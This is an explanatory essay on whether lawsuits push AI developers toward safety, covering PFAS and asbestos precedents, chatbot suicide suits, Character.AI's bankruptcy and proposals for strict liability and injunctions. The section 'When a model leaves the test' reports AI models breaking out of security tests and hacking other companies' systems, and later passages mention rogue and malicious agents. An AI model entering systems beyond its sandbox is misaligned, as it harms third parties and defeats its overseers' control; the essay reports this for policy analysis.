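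In December 2022, 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. It had not yet agreed to the water settlement, but it already faced thousands of claims over firefighting foam. 3M (2023) presented the exit and the settlement as parts of the same effort, and its chief executive later said that both would reduce risk. Fear of further liability probably contributed to the decision. But 3M also cited tighter regulation and changing expectations among customers and investors, and five European countries proposed a broad ban on PFAS within weeks of its announcement.

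Pressure from insurers is a less likely explanation for 3M's decision to stop making PFAS. Insurers' standard exclusion for PFAS claims came into use only in 2023, after 3M had made that decision, and 3M has continued to seek payment from its insurers for past harm. The exclusion may matter more to smaller companies that cannot afford to cover such claims themselves.

### The next persistent chemical

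A company considering a persistent chemical today has more reason to fear liability than DuPont did in 1984. Interest rates are lower, so payments far in the future matter more to the decision. With a 5% discount rate and 2% inflation, an 11% chance of having to pay the same penalties would have justified buying the incinerator, and 3M's three settlements would have had a present value of about $2.3 billion in 1984 instead of $390 million. Secrets may also be harder to keep. Since 2016 the EPA has had to assess existing chemicals as well as new ones, and documents from the PFOA cases have already led to suits over other PFAS.

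Because PFAS persist, each year's emissions add to what is already in the water, and a company that waits for proof of disease may by then owe money for decades of releases. 3M's settlements suggest that a supplier can owe more than its customers, because its chemicals reach so many places.

But a company could also conclude that it should avoid studying its chemicals, keep few records and switch to a substitute about which less is known. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, another PFAS, which is supposed to be less persistent but has uncertain long-term health effects. Shapira and Zingales propose rewarding employees who report pollution, as US law already rewards people who expose fraud against the government. They suspect that a DuPont employee would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars. One employee later said he had kept quiet because he needed his salary to support his family.

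## Do lawsuits push frontier AI developers to invest in safety?

So far, people have sued AI developers mainly over what a chatbot told one user. The resulting injuries can be fatal, but they are fairly common, they happen soon after the product's release, and the larger companies can afford to pay for them. They resemble road accidents more than asbestos disease, so if liability deters any harms from AI, it should deter these. It is harder to tell whether these suits also lead frontier developers to guard against a catastrophe.

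### Suits over chatbots

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. Garcia filed suit in a Florida federal court against the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech.

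In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas expressed in it, and kept Google in the case. The ruling meant only that the claims could succeed if Garcia proved the facts. She never had to prove them to a jury, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on terms they did not publish. News Radio 1450 WILM's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes a mediated settlement with the family. Other developers therefore learned that such a suit can survive a motion to dismiss, but they did not learn how much they might have to pay if they lost one.

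*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allegedly with ChatGPT's encouragement. His parents sued in California that August. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including for its effects on users' mental health.

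Many similar suits followed, and the California courts have combined some of them into a coordinated proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026. Four came from individuals represented by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a separate suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

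State attorneys general filed eight of the October complaints. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not, which is closer to a consumer protection claim than to a tort. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same questions at the same time.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued. Two months later it introduced a separate model for teenagers, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the following month and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

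The timing suggests that the suits had some effect, but the companies also faced other pressure. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from their chatbots. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Later that month, US senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day, citing news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI had promised better detection of distress three weeks before the Raines sued.

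Meta offers a rough comparison. It tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers in August 2025 after a Reuters investigation. It had not been sued over a chatbot death, though it faced other suits over children's safety. Bad publicity can evidently produce similar changes, but suits also create publicity. Garcia's and the Raines' complaints gave journalists and legislators long extracts from the children's conversations. The suits probably brought forward changes that public pressure would have forced eventually, much as Graham found with car design.

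### From chatbots to catastrophes

Even if the suits caused all of these changes, including parental controls and age checks, most of them address only the injuries that people sued over. Those two measures would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon or from breaking into a power company's network.

Precautions against common harms and catastrophic ones overlap more before release. If juries punish companies for cutting tests short, managers may allow more time before each launch, and developers use that time to test for dangerous capabilities as well as for harm to vulnerable users. Systems that scan conversations for signs of suicide could also scan for weapons research. But a company that only wants to avoid another chatbot lawsuit can limit its testing to self-harm.

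Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, suggests in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* why larger risks may get less attention. Trout argues that market forces add to the pressure of liability when a product hurts its own users or when the risk is small. Parents can cancel a subscription, but victims of a cyberattack may never have been customers and so would have no business to withdraw. Trout also finds that the young AI industry is prone to overconfidence and to availability bias, which means judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Lawsuits over past injuries could strengthen that bias by supplying vivid examples of one kind of harm.

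### What Character.AI had left

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Although it was never a leading frontier developer, its bankruptcy is a small test of whether an AI company would still have the money to compensate victims.

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy, it had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Even if Disney's payment is added to that amount, the total would be about $52 million, roughly 5% of the 2023 valuation.

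Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Koebler writes that the company described its legal costs as enormous but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The case shows that a company's ability to pay can disappear within about three years, which is not long for a contested injury suit, but it doesn't show that liability destroys AI companies.

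Character.AI wants to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would then owe nothing for injuries the platform had already caused. Anyone with an unpaid claim would have to seek a share of the sale money alongside other creditors, after lenders with a claim on particular assets had been paid. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company listed more than 200 creditors.

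In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders. Much of that money went to buy out investors, so plaintiffs could not expect to recover it from Character.AI. Google was also a party to the settlements that families reached in January, and a later victim with a claim only against Character.AI is likely to recover less.

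### Market value and what victims could collect

The leading developers are worth far more than Character.AI ever was, but a market valuation mostly reflects expected future profits, which a court cannot seize. Creditors can sell a bankrupt company's computers or, as the Manville asbestos trust did, take over its shares, but either way they get what the business is worth after the disaster.

Suppose a developer that investors value at $800 billion has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but at most $4 billion to the shareholders, who can lose no more than their $800 billion. If customers left after such a disaster and the government shut down the company's main products, leaving only $60 billion of saleable assets, victims would collect three cents for each dollar they had lost.

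In that case the shareholders would lose $740 billion even if nobody sued. Lawsuits could take only the remaining $60 billion, so tort law adds just $0.3 billion to the value of the precaution. The market value is a fair measure of what the owners could lose in a disaster, but it greatly overstates how much of that loss would come from lawsuits. Liability would add more if the business stayed profitable, for example because the public did not know which company's model was to blame until a trial established it.

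A disaster can cause more harm than any AI developer could pay for. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, several times what any AI developer is worth. Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta could pay for a $20 billion accident out of a few months' or a year's profits, provided that a court could reach the parent company's money and not just that of an AI subsidiary. Liability can therefore deter the richest developers from risking a wide range of harms, but it deters a heavily indebted start-up less because the start-up could pay for less of the damage.

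### What lawsuits can add

Liability gives developers a reason to take precautions that nobody else has thought to require, and strict liability does so even for precautions that a court could not observe. The researchers who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a rule that lets those companies choose their precautions is appealing.

Lawsuits also involve people who might otherwise have little say in a product launch. A pending claim gives a company's lawyers a reason to ask about test results. Investors and lenders have a reason to ask too, since they may bear the cost.

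Before trial, plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, a process called discovery. Ramakrishnan cites a study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds that found private lawyers directly helped start car recalls by investigating defects. DuPont's files had a similar effect on PFAS regulation. AI lawsuits have not yet revealed as much. The Raines made their allegations about rushed testing before discovery, and newspapers had already reported on the shortened tests in 2024. A company can also settle before its documents become public at trial.

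### The case for not looking

A developer that studies its model's dangers may produce evidence for future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs can use records of a risk to establish that the product caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk, which makes punitive damages possible. The company can use the same records to show its diligence, but it may still decide that not knowing is safer. DuPont's executives, for example, put off a study until somebody sued them. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because makers of other dangerous products have regulators who press them to test and disclose, and because society relies so heavily on AI companies to discover what their own models can do.

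Strict liability and negligence discourage different kinds of evidence. Under strict liability, the main dispute is over causation, so developers gain more by suppressing evidence about it. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that define the model, which would let anyone run a copy. If criminals use a copy in a cyberattack, victims will struggle to prove which model the criminals used. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, its logs might have provided that proof.

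Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose a cyberattack does $100 million of damage, and victims have a 50% chance of tracing it to the developer's model if the model runs on the developer's servers, but a 10% chance if the developer has published the weights. Suppose the chance that a jury finds the developer careless is 50% in the first case and 80% in the second, because publishing the weights was riskier.

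| Rule | Expected payment, model on own servers | Expected payment, weights published | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Negligence | $25 million | $8 million | $17 million |

Negligence makes the harder-to-trace release less attractive, as Ramakrishnan says, but the developer still saves money by choosing it.

Evidence of what a developer knew matters more under negligence than under strict liability. An internal warning that managers ignored may decide a negligence case against the developer. A strictly liable developer owes compensation with or without the warning, although a jury that sees it may still award more for pain or add punitive damages. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for faults, because it will pay for the harm whether it looked or not. Negligence can give it a similar reason if courts treat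 a failure to test as careless. The *Borel* court did something close to this when it held that asbestos manufacturers had to test their own products.

Many AI safety tests produce evidence both of what the developer knew and of what the model could do. If a test shows that a model can plan a cyberattack, a victim can use it to argue that the developer knew of the danger and that the model was capable of the attack. The liability rule under which the test helps victims more will therefore discourage testing more. Strict liability is probably the better rule for encouraging tests of a chatbot whose developer keeps every conversation, since victims can usually show what the model did. For published weights, it is probably the worse rule because causation is hard to prove.

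Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could authorize extra damages against a developer that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or that never hired independent auditors. The extra damages might have to be very large. In the strict liability example, if concealment cut the chance of a successful suit from 50% to 10%, it would lower the developer's expected liability unless the developer owed at least $500 million when caught, five times the harm. Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors personally liable for some catastrophes, but he doubts that any change to liability would fully solve the problem.

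There is little direct evidence yet that AI companies avoid research for fear of lawsuits. They still publish test results, and several have admitted to embarrassing incidents. But they can see how plaintiffs use such admissions. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general cited OpenAI's own statements about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that OpenAI's agents can act maliciously.

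### Racing

An early release can be worth more than the liability it adds. Suppose launching a month before a rival earns a developer $500 million but requires skipping tests that would have cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. Skipping them adds $100 million in expected liability, so the developer launches. It would wait only if its liability for the accident exceeded $50 billion.

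Liability helps in one respect, because a careful company in a race has to worry that a careless rival will overtake it, and liability raises the rival's costs too. It helps less if the rival is close to bankruptcy or beyond the reach of the courts.

Trout describes other effects of competition that liability does not remove. Safety research is expensive to begin, and rivals can copy the results. A developer that pays for it reduces its own expected liability but receives nothing for the accidents it prevents at other companies. An AI disaster comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would also damage the reputation of every AI company, and the one that caused it would bear only part of that loss.

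A very large claim could even make the race worse. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer in financial distress might rush to build a more powerful system, hoping to earn enough to survive, which is a version of "gambling for resurrection".

### A malfunction rule or strict liability?

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. His proposed "malfunction doctrine" borrows from product liability and from an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a surgical tool is left inside a patient. If a model behaved in a clearly defective way, the plaintiff could go before a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

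He offers two tests for a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would count as a malfunction under either test. With these tests, plaintiffs would depend less on expert witnesses. Such witnesses are hard to find because many independent specialists used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to test new models.

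If carelessness is easier to prove, plaintiffs have less reason to search company files. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this drawback but expects it to be modest, because plaintiffs can still win larger jury awards with evidence of bad conduct.

Ramakrishnan has a further reply to Weil's argument that negligence cannot reach dangers nobody knows how to prevent. He could find no AI developer that has argued in court that nobody knew how to prevent the harm. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. A developer that admitted releasing a model it could not control would invite punitive damages. This is a good answer for suits over chatbots, where the danger was familiar by the time of the later cases. It is less reassuring for a first catastrophe of an unfamiliar kind, when a developer could truthfully say it had followed the industry's best practice.

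Ramakrishnan's other main objection to strict liability is that it can discourage developers from releasing models whose benefits go mostly to the public. Suppose that publishing a security model would prevent $10 billion of cybercrime, enable $3 billion of new attacks, and earn the developer $2 billion. Publishing would leave society better off, but a strictly liable developer would refuse because it would pay for all $3 billion of harm and earn only $2 billion. A court applying negligence could consider the full $10 billion benefit, though it is unclear whether a jury could estimate such figures. A government could instead pay the developer for the public benefit.

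In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, which sets out a model bill that would impose strict liability only for very large harms. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over 12 months. The AI model must be general-purpose, capable of catastrophic harm and trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

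| Proposal | Which harms | What victims must show about care | Can a careful developer avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine | Harm from clearly defective behaviour | A malfunction is enough to reach a jury | Yes, if the jury finds that it took reasonable care |
| Weil's strict liability | Harm from frontier AI as an unusually dangerous activity | Nothing | No |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Catastrophic harm from the largest models | Nothing | No |

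The institute's bill goes further in some ways than the usual rule for explosives. The "deep pockets" rule that spread asbestos liability would apply to every frontier developer in the chain that produced a model, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed. The bill exempts companies that only use the model. It also voids contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's liability. A developer that publishes its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

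Strict liability should work well for a $5 billion accident caused by a developer worth hundreds of billions. For harms larger than the developer could pay, it lacks the advantage that negligence had in the $200 billion example, where a developer that took proper care owed nothing. The bill keeps negligence claims available, but that would not restore the advantage, because a developer that won the negligence case would still owe damages under strict liability. None of the bill's key provisions requires a developer to have insurance or set money aside.

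Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which would continue to give developers a reason to prefer releases that leave no logs. However, the 12-month rule might cover more than the word "catastrophic" suggests. If plaintiffs could prove that one company's chatbot had caused 100 suicides in a year, the company would apparently be strictly liable for them.

### When a model leaves the test

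In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents at Meta and Google.

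Carelessness would be fairly easy to argue in such a case. Connecting a test to the internet by mistake looks like a breach of reasonable care, and breaking into a stranger's computers, as the model did, would be a crime if a person did it. Strict product liability would probably not apply, because the developer had not sold anything. Ramakrishnan gives a model escaping from internal testing as an example of a danger that negligence covers and product liability doesn't.

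The organisation whose system the model entered could sue, but it would have trouble showing a kind of loss that the law compensates. It might have spent heavily on investigators and repairs without suffering any injury or physical damage, and courts are wary of negligence claims for financial loss alone. The federal law against hacking lets some victims sue once their losses reach $5,000, but it targets intentional intrusions and bars civil claims for negligently designed software. Older property torts do not fit well either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court required harm to a computer or its functioning before the owner could sue over unwanted electronic messages. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to create a new duty of care for developers, borrowing from the hacking law.

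If the courts did so and the victim proved $3 million in costs, a developer with revenue of $30 billion a year would bring in enough to cover the award in less than an hour. The award would be proportionate to the damage done, but the same mistake might have let a model into a hospital's systems, and compensation does not cover harm that only nearly happened. Only punitive damages could make the payment large. The embarrassment and lost staff time from the incidents probably hurt the developers more than any likely judgment would.

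State governments can bring such a case without relying on a private victim's repair costs. Iowa's October complaint against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, it could affect how developers run tests more than any individual claim for cleanup costs.

Congress has also begun to consider the gap. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and is meant to clarify who is liable when AI agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the Senate Commerce Committee's leading Democrat published a plan for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Trump administration has embraced liability too (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).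 A clear right to sue would make victims more likely to be paid, but $3 million of damage would still be too small a sum for a large developer to notice.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a harsher bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters of this approach argue that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. The law students whom Cardi and colleagues surveyed responded much more to criminal penalties than to tort liability, and the threat of prison does not depend on how much a company owns. But that threat would also give managers a much stronger reason to keep quiet about a failed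 test than the risk that their company might owe $3 million.

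## Can a court act before the harm has happened?

Negligence requires an injury, so a careless driver who hits nobody owes no damages, and someone who fears a disaster next year has no claim for damages today. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, gives two reasons why courts rarely step in before an injury. First, a court cannot know until someone is hurt whether careless conduct will hurt anyone. Second, people who fear an accident seldom know who will cause it, so they ask for speed limits and police patrols instead of suing.

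Courts make exceptions, and these matter for deterrence because an early order reaches a firm while the managers who made the decision are still in charge and the firm still has money.

### Orders to stop

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Most injunctions against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone are based on nuisance. Private nuisance is the tort of unreasonably interfering with other people's use of their land. Neighbours usually know where the danger is coming from, and Wright, in *Private Nuisance Law*, calls private nuisance one of the few wrongs that courts can feasibly prevent. American lawyers call a threatened nuisance an anticipatory nuisance, and English lawyers call the order against it a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears".

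The leading American case is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services*. SCA ran a chemical landfill partly inside an Illinois village and above an abandoned coal mine. It buried cyanide, arsenic and toxic chemicals called PCBs there. The village, the county and the state attorney general sued. Their experts testified that the ground would sink and crack, letting the chemicals into the groundwater, and that the waste might explode. SCA's experts disagreed, and state regulators had licensed the site. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the landfill and dig everything up.

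The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in 1981. It ruled that a court can stop an activity that is "highly probable" to cause a nuisance without waiting for the injury. SCA's permits did not change the outcome, because the regulators had relied on the company's own data, which the trial had shown to be inaccurate. But the case also involved present harm, as SCA did not dispute that spills, dust and smells from the site were already bothering the village.

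A 2% chance of killing thousands of people would fail the "highly probable" test. The lower appeals court in *Wilsonville* had used a more flexible test from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that test, the more serious the threatened harm, the less a court is justified in dismissing it as too remote. *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases* (2020) attributes this reasoning to the state's supreme court, but the passages it cites come from the lower court. Most American courts still require something close to high probability, and one in Tennessee required harm to be imminent and certain. In *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance*, Smith (2005) argues that plaintiffs rarely use the doctrine because of this burden of proof, and wants courts to weigh probability and magnitude together.

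English judges have moved further in that direction. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), the judge said he would act at once if substantial damage were certain, but doubted that anyone could be certain in a case of that kind. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), the Court of Appeal treated the required probability of harm as varying with the circumstances. The judge in *Vastint Leeds BV v Persons Unknown* (2018) added that courts must bear in mind very serious and irreparable harms. English courts still usually look for a strong probability, as Mrs Justice Falk did in *RGCM Ltd v Lockwood & Ors*.

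### A small chance of a vast loss

At least one American court has acted to prevent an unlikely harm. In *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), a railway feared landslides because a mining company was removing the underground coal pillars that held up a Kentucky mountainside. The trial judge refused to intervene because money could pay for damaged track and a landslide would hit a passing train only by an unlikely coincidence. A federal appeals court reversed the decision because it would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Applied literally, that principle would also prohibit running trains, since every journey carries some risk of death.

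Johnson examines a much more extreme case, a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a giant physics experiment near Geneva. Before it began operating, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, while the laboratory saw no conceivable danger. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed the suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not have to decide who was right.

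The plaintiffs would have needed a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before a full trial. Under one version of the test, they had to raise serious questions and show that refusing the order would cause much more hardship than granting it. A claim that the world could end always meets the second condition, so the case would have depended on whether the black-hole theory was serious, and Johnson doubts that any judge could have checked the physics. Federal courts have been stricter since *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

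Learned Hand's formula doesn't solve the problem. If human extinction is an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is an infinite expected loss, and a court would have to ban almost everything. The judge and scholar Richard Posner instead valued extinction, very conservatively, at a loss of $600 trillion. Under that valuation, the expected loss is $600 if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion and $600 million if it is one in a million. A judge's decision could depend entirely on which probability the judge believed. Expert witnesses would be of limited help, because every physicist who understood the question had a personal stake in the answer.

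### Check-ups for people who are still healthy

People exposed to asbestos or PFAS have often not yet become ill. Some courts make the company responsible pay for medical monitoring, which means regular tests that could catch the disease early.

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a commuter railway near New York, spent about an hour of every working day for three years removing asbestos insulation. He was healthy when he sued. One of his experts estimated that the exposure had added 1% to 5% to his risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease, and the other put it at 1% to 3%. The railway admitted negligence, but in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against his claims for the cost of future check-ups and for his distress. The justices feared unpredictable liability and a flood of minor claims. Bexis (2023), writing on a blog for lawyers who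 defend drug companies, quotes their warning that tens of millions of people might have had exposures that would justify some kind of monitoring.

Supporters of medical monitoring see the cost of medical tests as an injury in itself. In *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984), a federal appeals court gave the example of a careless motorcyclist who knocks someone down. If doctors order tests for a head injury, the court reasoned, the motorcyclist should pay for them even if they show no injury.

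*Bridging the Gap* counts 28 states whose courts reject medical monitoring claims and 13, plus the District of Columbia, whose courts allow them, though several do so only in limited circumstances. New Hampshire's highest court rejected such claims in a 2023 PFAS case, holding that neither a higher risk of illness nor the present cost of tests is an injury, according to Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023). The law firm Dechert (2025) reports that a Colorado appeals court reached the same conclusion about people exposed to a factory's emissions. In August 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) declined to review that decision, although one justice would have considered whether increased risk plus the cost of tests is enough to support a claim.

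Vermont's legislature created a right to monitoring. In 2025, the state's supreme court ruled that the right covers only people exposed after 1 July 2022, but that they can sue a company that sold the substance before that date, according to Justia's *Vermont Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*.

Making companies pay for medical monitoring could greatly strengthen their incentive to prevent slow diseases. In the earlier example, a company exposed 10,000 workers to a chemical that caused 100 extra cancers. Suppose it would owe $1 million for each cancer in 30 years. Discounted at 7%, that liability is worth about $13 million today. Testing every worker for those 30 years, at $300 each per year, has a present cost of about $37 million, and the company has to start paying immediately. Workers also don't have to prove what caused a tumour. However, the bill depends more on the price of the tests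 than on the danger. If doctors recommended the same tests for a chemical that caused only ten cancers, the company would pay just as much for monitoring, and if no useful test existed, it would pay nothing.

### Suits by governments

The law professor Leslie Kendrick gives the usual definition of a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. Governments can sue over a public nuisance, but a private person generally can't unless they have suffered a special injury, different from everyone else's. A danger that threatens everybody equally may therefore give no private person a claim.

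The opioid cases tested the limits of public nuisance law. Local governments and states brought more than 3,000 suits, alleging that companies had flooded communities with addictive painkillers. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's highest court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that public nuisance does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. Ohio's highest court rejected similar claims in 2024 because the state's product liability statute had replaced them. The companies still had strong reasons to settle, and Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion. Tobacco companies had earlier settled with the states for $246 billion.

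These suits came long after the harm had begun. Governments often asked for an "abatement fund" to pay for addiction treatment. Although the term suggests prevention, a federal appeals court held that money to treat people already addicted was a traditional form of damages when local governments sought such a fund from Express Scripts, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The opioid cases show that public nuisance suits can produce very large payments, but *Wilsonville* is better evidence that they can stop a danger early.

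### Paying for the risk itself

The law professor Glen Robinson proposed in 1985 that courts award damages for creating a risk, whether or not anyone falls ill. In theory, this solves the problem of firms that cannot pay for a catastrophe. In the $200 billion example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chose the $10 million safety regime under strict liability. If it instead had to pay in advance for the expected harm that remained, the $10 million regime would cost it $2.01 billion in total and the $200 million regime $400 million. It would choose the $200 million regime, which is also best for society, and could easily afford the charge.

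However, the court would have to measure the risk. Moving from the $50 million regime to the $200 million one costs the developer $150 million and should reduce the charge by $800 million. If the court's estimates were all ten times too low, the charge would fall by only $80 million and the developer would stay with the cheaper regime. Errors of that size are plausible. Even for asbestos, which doctors had studied for decades, one of Buckley's own experts gave a range for the risk whose top was five times its bottom.

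It is also unclear who should receive the money. If a company paid every exposed worker for a 3% risk of cancer, those who developed cancer would have received only 3% of their loss, and the rest would have been paid for a disease they never got. Every exposed person would have a claim, and the justices in *Buckley* feared such a flood of claims. For a danger to the whole country, a $200 million charge comes to about 59 cents per American. Nobody would sue for that, so a government would have to collect the charge, much like a tax.

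### Standing

To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A future injury can count if it is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance lost because they could not show that anyone was about to intercept their calls. The Supreme Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in some cases.

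In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can support a request for an injunction, but that risk alone does not support damages. A credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for this because the company had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because they had faced only a risk that the company would send theirs. This limit on damages makes Robinson's proposal very difficult to carry out in federal court.

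Even when a court accepts the injury, the case fails if no court order could remedy it. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), young people asked for a national plan to reduce fossil fuel emissions. The Harvard Law Review's *Federal Courts* (2021) explains that the appeals court held it had no power to order one. States sometimes have more success in establishing standing. When eight of them sued five large power companies over carbon emissions, the Supreme Court split 4–4 on standing, which let the case continue. It then unanimously rejected the claim because Congress had given the job of regulating those emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. State courts set their own rules on standing, but the Colorado monitoring case also failed for lack of standing.

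### Before a model is released

Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model that could help attackers shut down power grids. A worried citizen who sued would probably fail to show either standing or special injury. An electricity company would have a better claim if tests showed that the model could break into its systems. The most promising plaintiff is a state attorney general, suing for public nuisance in the state's own courts. Attorneys general are already suing OpenAI over harms to chatbot users.

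The developer's own documents might supply some of the evidence. Many developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each would trigger, and some states now require the largest developers to do so. If a model has one of these abilities but lacks the promised safeguard, the framework identifies both the danger and a precaution the developer itself considered feasible. The documents are less useful for showing how likely a disaster is. A published assessment that the risk is low would help the developer in court, and even an admitted 1% chance of catastrophe would fail the "highly probable" test.

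A court that weighed the gravity of a harm against its probability might still act. Suppose another month of work would remove a 1% chance of $200 billion in harm, and the delay would cost the developer $500 million, as in the earlier example of a race. The delay is worthwhile because the expected harm is $2 billion. At a 0.1% chance, the expected harm is only $200 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. The break-even point is a 0.25% chance, and with no such catastrophes on record, honest experts could easily disagree about whether a model's risk is above or below it.

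The case for an injunction is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because no court could recall the copies afterwards. It is weaker for a training run, because outsiders may not know the run is happening and nobody can test a model that does not yet exist.

Judges may also be poorly equipped to decide such cases. In a dispute over sewage in Lake Michigan, a trial judge admitted that the expert testimony was "over the heads of all of us". In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court let a polluting cement plant keep running if it paid its neighbours permanent damages, partly because the court thought controlling the dust would take research by the whole industry.

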